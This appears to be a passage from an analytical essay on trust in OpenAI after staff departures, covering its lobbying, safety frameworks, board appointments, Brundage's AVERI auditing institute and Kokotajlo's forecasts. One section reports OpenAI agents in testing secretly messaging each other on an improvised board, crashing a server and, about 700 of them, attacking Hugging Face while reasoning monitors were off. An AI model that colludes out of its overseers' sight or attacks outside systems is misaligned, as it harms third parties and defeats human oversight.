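OpenAI's call for national rules is harder to judge. In 2023 its policy researchers helped write a paper proposing compulsory standards and perhaps licences, so the company moved back towards their view after most of them had left. It has also long preferred federal rules to state ones. A strict national law would be a real concession, but a weak law that replaced California's could leave OpenAI with fewer duties than before.

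Altman's pledge could increase trust more because outsiders would not have to rely on OpenAI's own account. Its effect depends on what the evaluators can see, who pays them, and whether they can publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval.

### Other reasons for distrust

The board crisis came five months before Kokotajlo resigned. Toner, who lost her board seat in the crisis, had her own reasons to distrust OpenAI's leaders, and so did the safety researchers who had hoped the nonprofit's directors could restrain Altman. Some of those who left later were reacting to the same crisis, so their exits partly spread existing distrust.

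The restructuring drew attention from a wider public, including the nonprofits and labour groups that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it valued their voice but that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Someone can object to a charity's conversion without knowing or caring who worked on its policy team.

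OpenAI's lobbying conflicted more directly with its public statements. People who had heard Altman ask Congress for regulation could read the company's later letters about California bills. The departing researchers drew attention to the conflict, but the letters would have been public anyway.

The company's written safety commitments have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found the new framework narrower. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the Preparedness Framework, but says only that it "may" seek outside input in the new one. The new framework also deals mostly with models the company releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers those it uses internally too.

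OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the narrower framework, so a sceptic could fairly conclude that it was more cautious about commitments that could be enforced. A more innocent explanation is that any company's lawyers would include only what the law requires in a legally binding document, and OpenAI has continued to use the broader framework.

By 2026 the behaviour of OpenAI's own AI agents had given people another reason for doubt. In Not For Private Gain's September update, the sequence before the attack on Hugging Face looks like a series of missed chances:

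- In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents that were meant to work separately exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.
- Later that month, about 700 agents took part in the attack. The systems that should have monitored their reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

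Zico Kolter had described delays to releases in court, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. His safety committee's power to stop a release was of little use if nobody told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Another test is whether OpenAI meets the deadline it agreed to, 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, for having a second director besides Kolter who sits only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the company's board. Both run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

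The resignations of 2024 matter much less to someone whose distrust began with the attack on Hugging Face, though they may have played an indirect part. Some AI researchers oppose quitting in protest because they think companies usually replace people who worry about risk with people who worry less. If they are right, the resignations could have made OpenAI less trustworthy, in addition to reducing outside trust in it. Outsiders have no good way to test this, and even without its former policy team, OpenAI had technical and security staff whose job was to prevent such an attack.

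The resignations probably lowered trust most among people who already followed AI policy closely, and mainly their trust in OpenAI's promises. The exit agreements brought the story to a wider audience, but OpenAI's conduct since then is enough for people new to the subject to judge it by.

### Brundage's auditing institute

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that calls for independent audits of the leading AI companies, to reduce the need to trust them. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

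In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and comparing its systems and practices with a standard. This is broader than testing one model, and auditors would need secure access to information that the company does not publish.

An outside tester with ordinary access to a model can try to make it misbehave. An auditor with access to internal records could also find out whether the company ran its own tests before or after its staff began using the model. The timing of tests is an issue at OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

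Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a paper alongside AVERI's launch that defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is close to what companies already do, with some outside testing and limited access. Level 4 would give governments enough confidence to rely on the results in an international treaty. AVERI mostly wants others to carry out the audits, though it plans some pilot projects. Its staff have helped write a first standard for AI evaluators, which Brundage called only a "bronze standard".

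His colleague Sean McGregor has also developed BenchRisk, a method for judging the quality of the tests themselves. An auditor could use it to confirm that a company's private tests are sound without publishing them, which would help companies that fear revealing secrets.

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years. At that rate, the money would last about 14 months. The donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the funding.

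AVERI's independence is not perfect. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards and insures AI products, so it could profit from a market for audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have offered free credits for their models. Dean Ball advised AVERI at its launch, six months before he joined OpenAI to run its new policy team. These connections are much weaker than a salary from OpenAI, but Brundage would presumably want an auditor to disclose them.

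Miles Brundage receives many invitations to speak and advise. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he discussed weaknesses in California's and New York's laws and argued for auditing whole organisations instead of single models. He also advises the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile published by IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. These invitations show that people think he is worth hearing. But many of the same people already read his work when he was at OpenAI, so the invitations are little evidence of whether leaving made him more convincing.

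A change in the law would be better evidence. Illinois has passed SB 315, a bill requiring independent audits, which is close to what AVERI wants. There is no public sign that legislators adopted the idea because of Brundage, and others had also proposed audits. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company yet had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

### Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project

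Brundage wants evidence that a suspicious reader could check today. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project instead uses detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* to show what rapid AI progress might look like, and readers have to wait to see whether those forecasts are accurate.

After Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his warnings could no longer be dismissed as advertising for his employer's products. It was also hard to accuse him of speaking for money, because he had been willing to lose most of his family's wealth. Neither fact makes his predictions of when AGI will arrive more accurate. When he moved his median estimate into the 2030s, some readers could see an honest response to evidence, while others could see a doomsday prediction being postponed.

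People's trust in his forecasts can therefore change separately from their trust in his account of OpenAI. If AGI takes until 2045, people will reasonably trust his forecasts less, but he will still have been right that OpenAI's exit papers threatened his equity. Similarly, an early AGI would not prove what he said about how OpenAI's managers made decisions in 2023.
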